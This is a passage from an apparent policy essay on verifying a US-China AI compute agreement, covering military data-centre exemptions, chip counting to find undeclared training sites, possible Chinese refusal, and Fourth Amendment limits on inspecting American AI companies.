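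Military sites are harder to inspect. The Iran deal gave inspectors close access to civilian nuclear plants but not to the bases where Iran had reportedly carried out explosives tests. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission as necessary to reach any deal. An AI agreement could similarly leave out military data centres below a certain size. Each government would then have to accept that the other might be doing forbidden work there, and a higher size limit would leave room for more of it.

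### Could China keep a site off the list?

Under most of the designs, auditors would look for undeclared sites by counting chips. They would add up what the chipmakers had produced and sold, subtract the chips that inspectors had seen, and look for the rest. This would require better records than exist today. A 4 per cent error in counting the Chinese chips whose owners Epoch could not identify would be enough to hide a whole run at the 10²⁶ cap.

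Access to Chinese chip factories and challenge inspections when the figures were inconsistent would reduce the error. Inspectors would still need outside intelligence to decide where to look. Together these methods would make hiding a large site risky but could not rule it out, which is a good reason to keep each step short enough that missing a hidden site would not be fatal.

### What if China says no?

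China has long resisted intrusive arms control and may reject all of this. A writer for China-US Focus observes that each government first asks whether a proposal for cooperation helps the other side. By that test, an offer that opened Chinese laboratories to Americans but kept U.S. chip controls would look bad to Beijing.

An early Chinese refusal would do the United States very little harm. In the staged example, Washington would learn of it at step 2 or step 4, before American companies had stopped any training runs. American critics could then fairly say that China had rejected a checkable limit, which would be better evidence than their guesses about its intentions. The United States would be in the same position as before, still facing the dangers of an unrestrained race.

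Governments also change their minds. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections for decades, but in the mid-1980s, according to Coe and Vaynman, they concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence than Soviet power. Chinese leaders might conclude something similar if an accident at home frightened them.

### American law and private premises

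American law creates an obstacle to inspections that China does not have. The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. If an American AI company refused to admit inspectors, the government would normally need a warrant.

The United States has solved most of this problem before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, including private ones. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it insisted on a procedure for owners who refuse inspection. For a routine visit to a declared plant, officials need only an administrative warrant. The judge must find that the plant falls under the rules and that the inspectors chose it fairly, but needs no evidence that the owner has done anything wrong. The Supreme Court had approved similar warrants for workplace safety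 inspections in 1978.

For a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. Courts have had little chance to test the stricter procedure, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

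Under similar rules for AI, judges would probably allow routine chip counts at declared data centres. They would find it much harder to grant a Chinese request to search a suspect American site. A satellite picture of cooling towers would hardly amount to probable cause, and Beijing might be unwilling to reveal better evidence. The company could then lawfully keep the inspectors out, which would put the United States in breach, while Chinese officials could order any building in China to be opened. In this case American courts would make it harder for the United States to keep its promise, the reverse of what critics of AI agreements expect.

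Congress could narrow this gap by making consent to inspection a condition of a licence to run a large data centre. Courts have let officials inspect a few closely regulated industries, such as mines and gun dealers, without a warrant, but it is uncertain whether they would treat AI the same way. Inspecting whole labs would be harder to defend in court than counting chips, because foreign officials would be reading private companies' messages and code all year round. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government might also have to compensate a company whose secrets leaked. These legal protections don't cover government data centres, so the president could decide whether to open them to inspectors without asking a judge.
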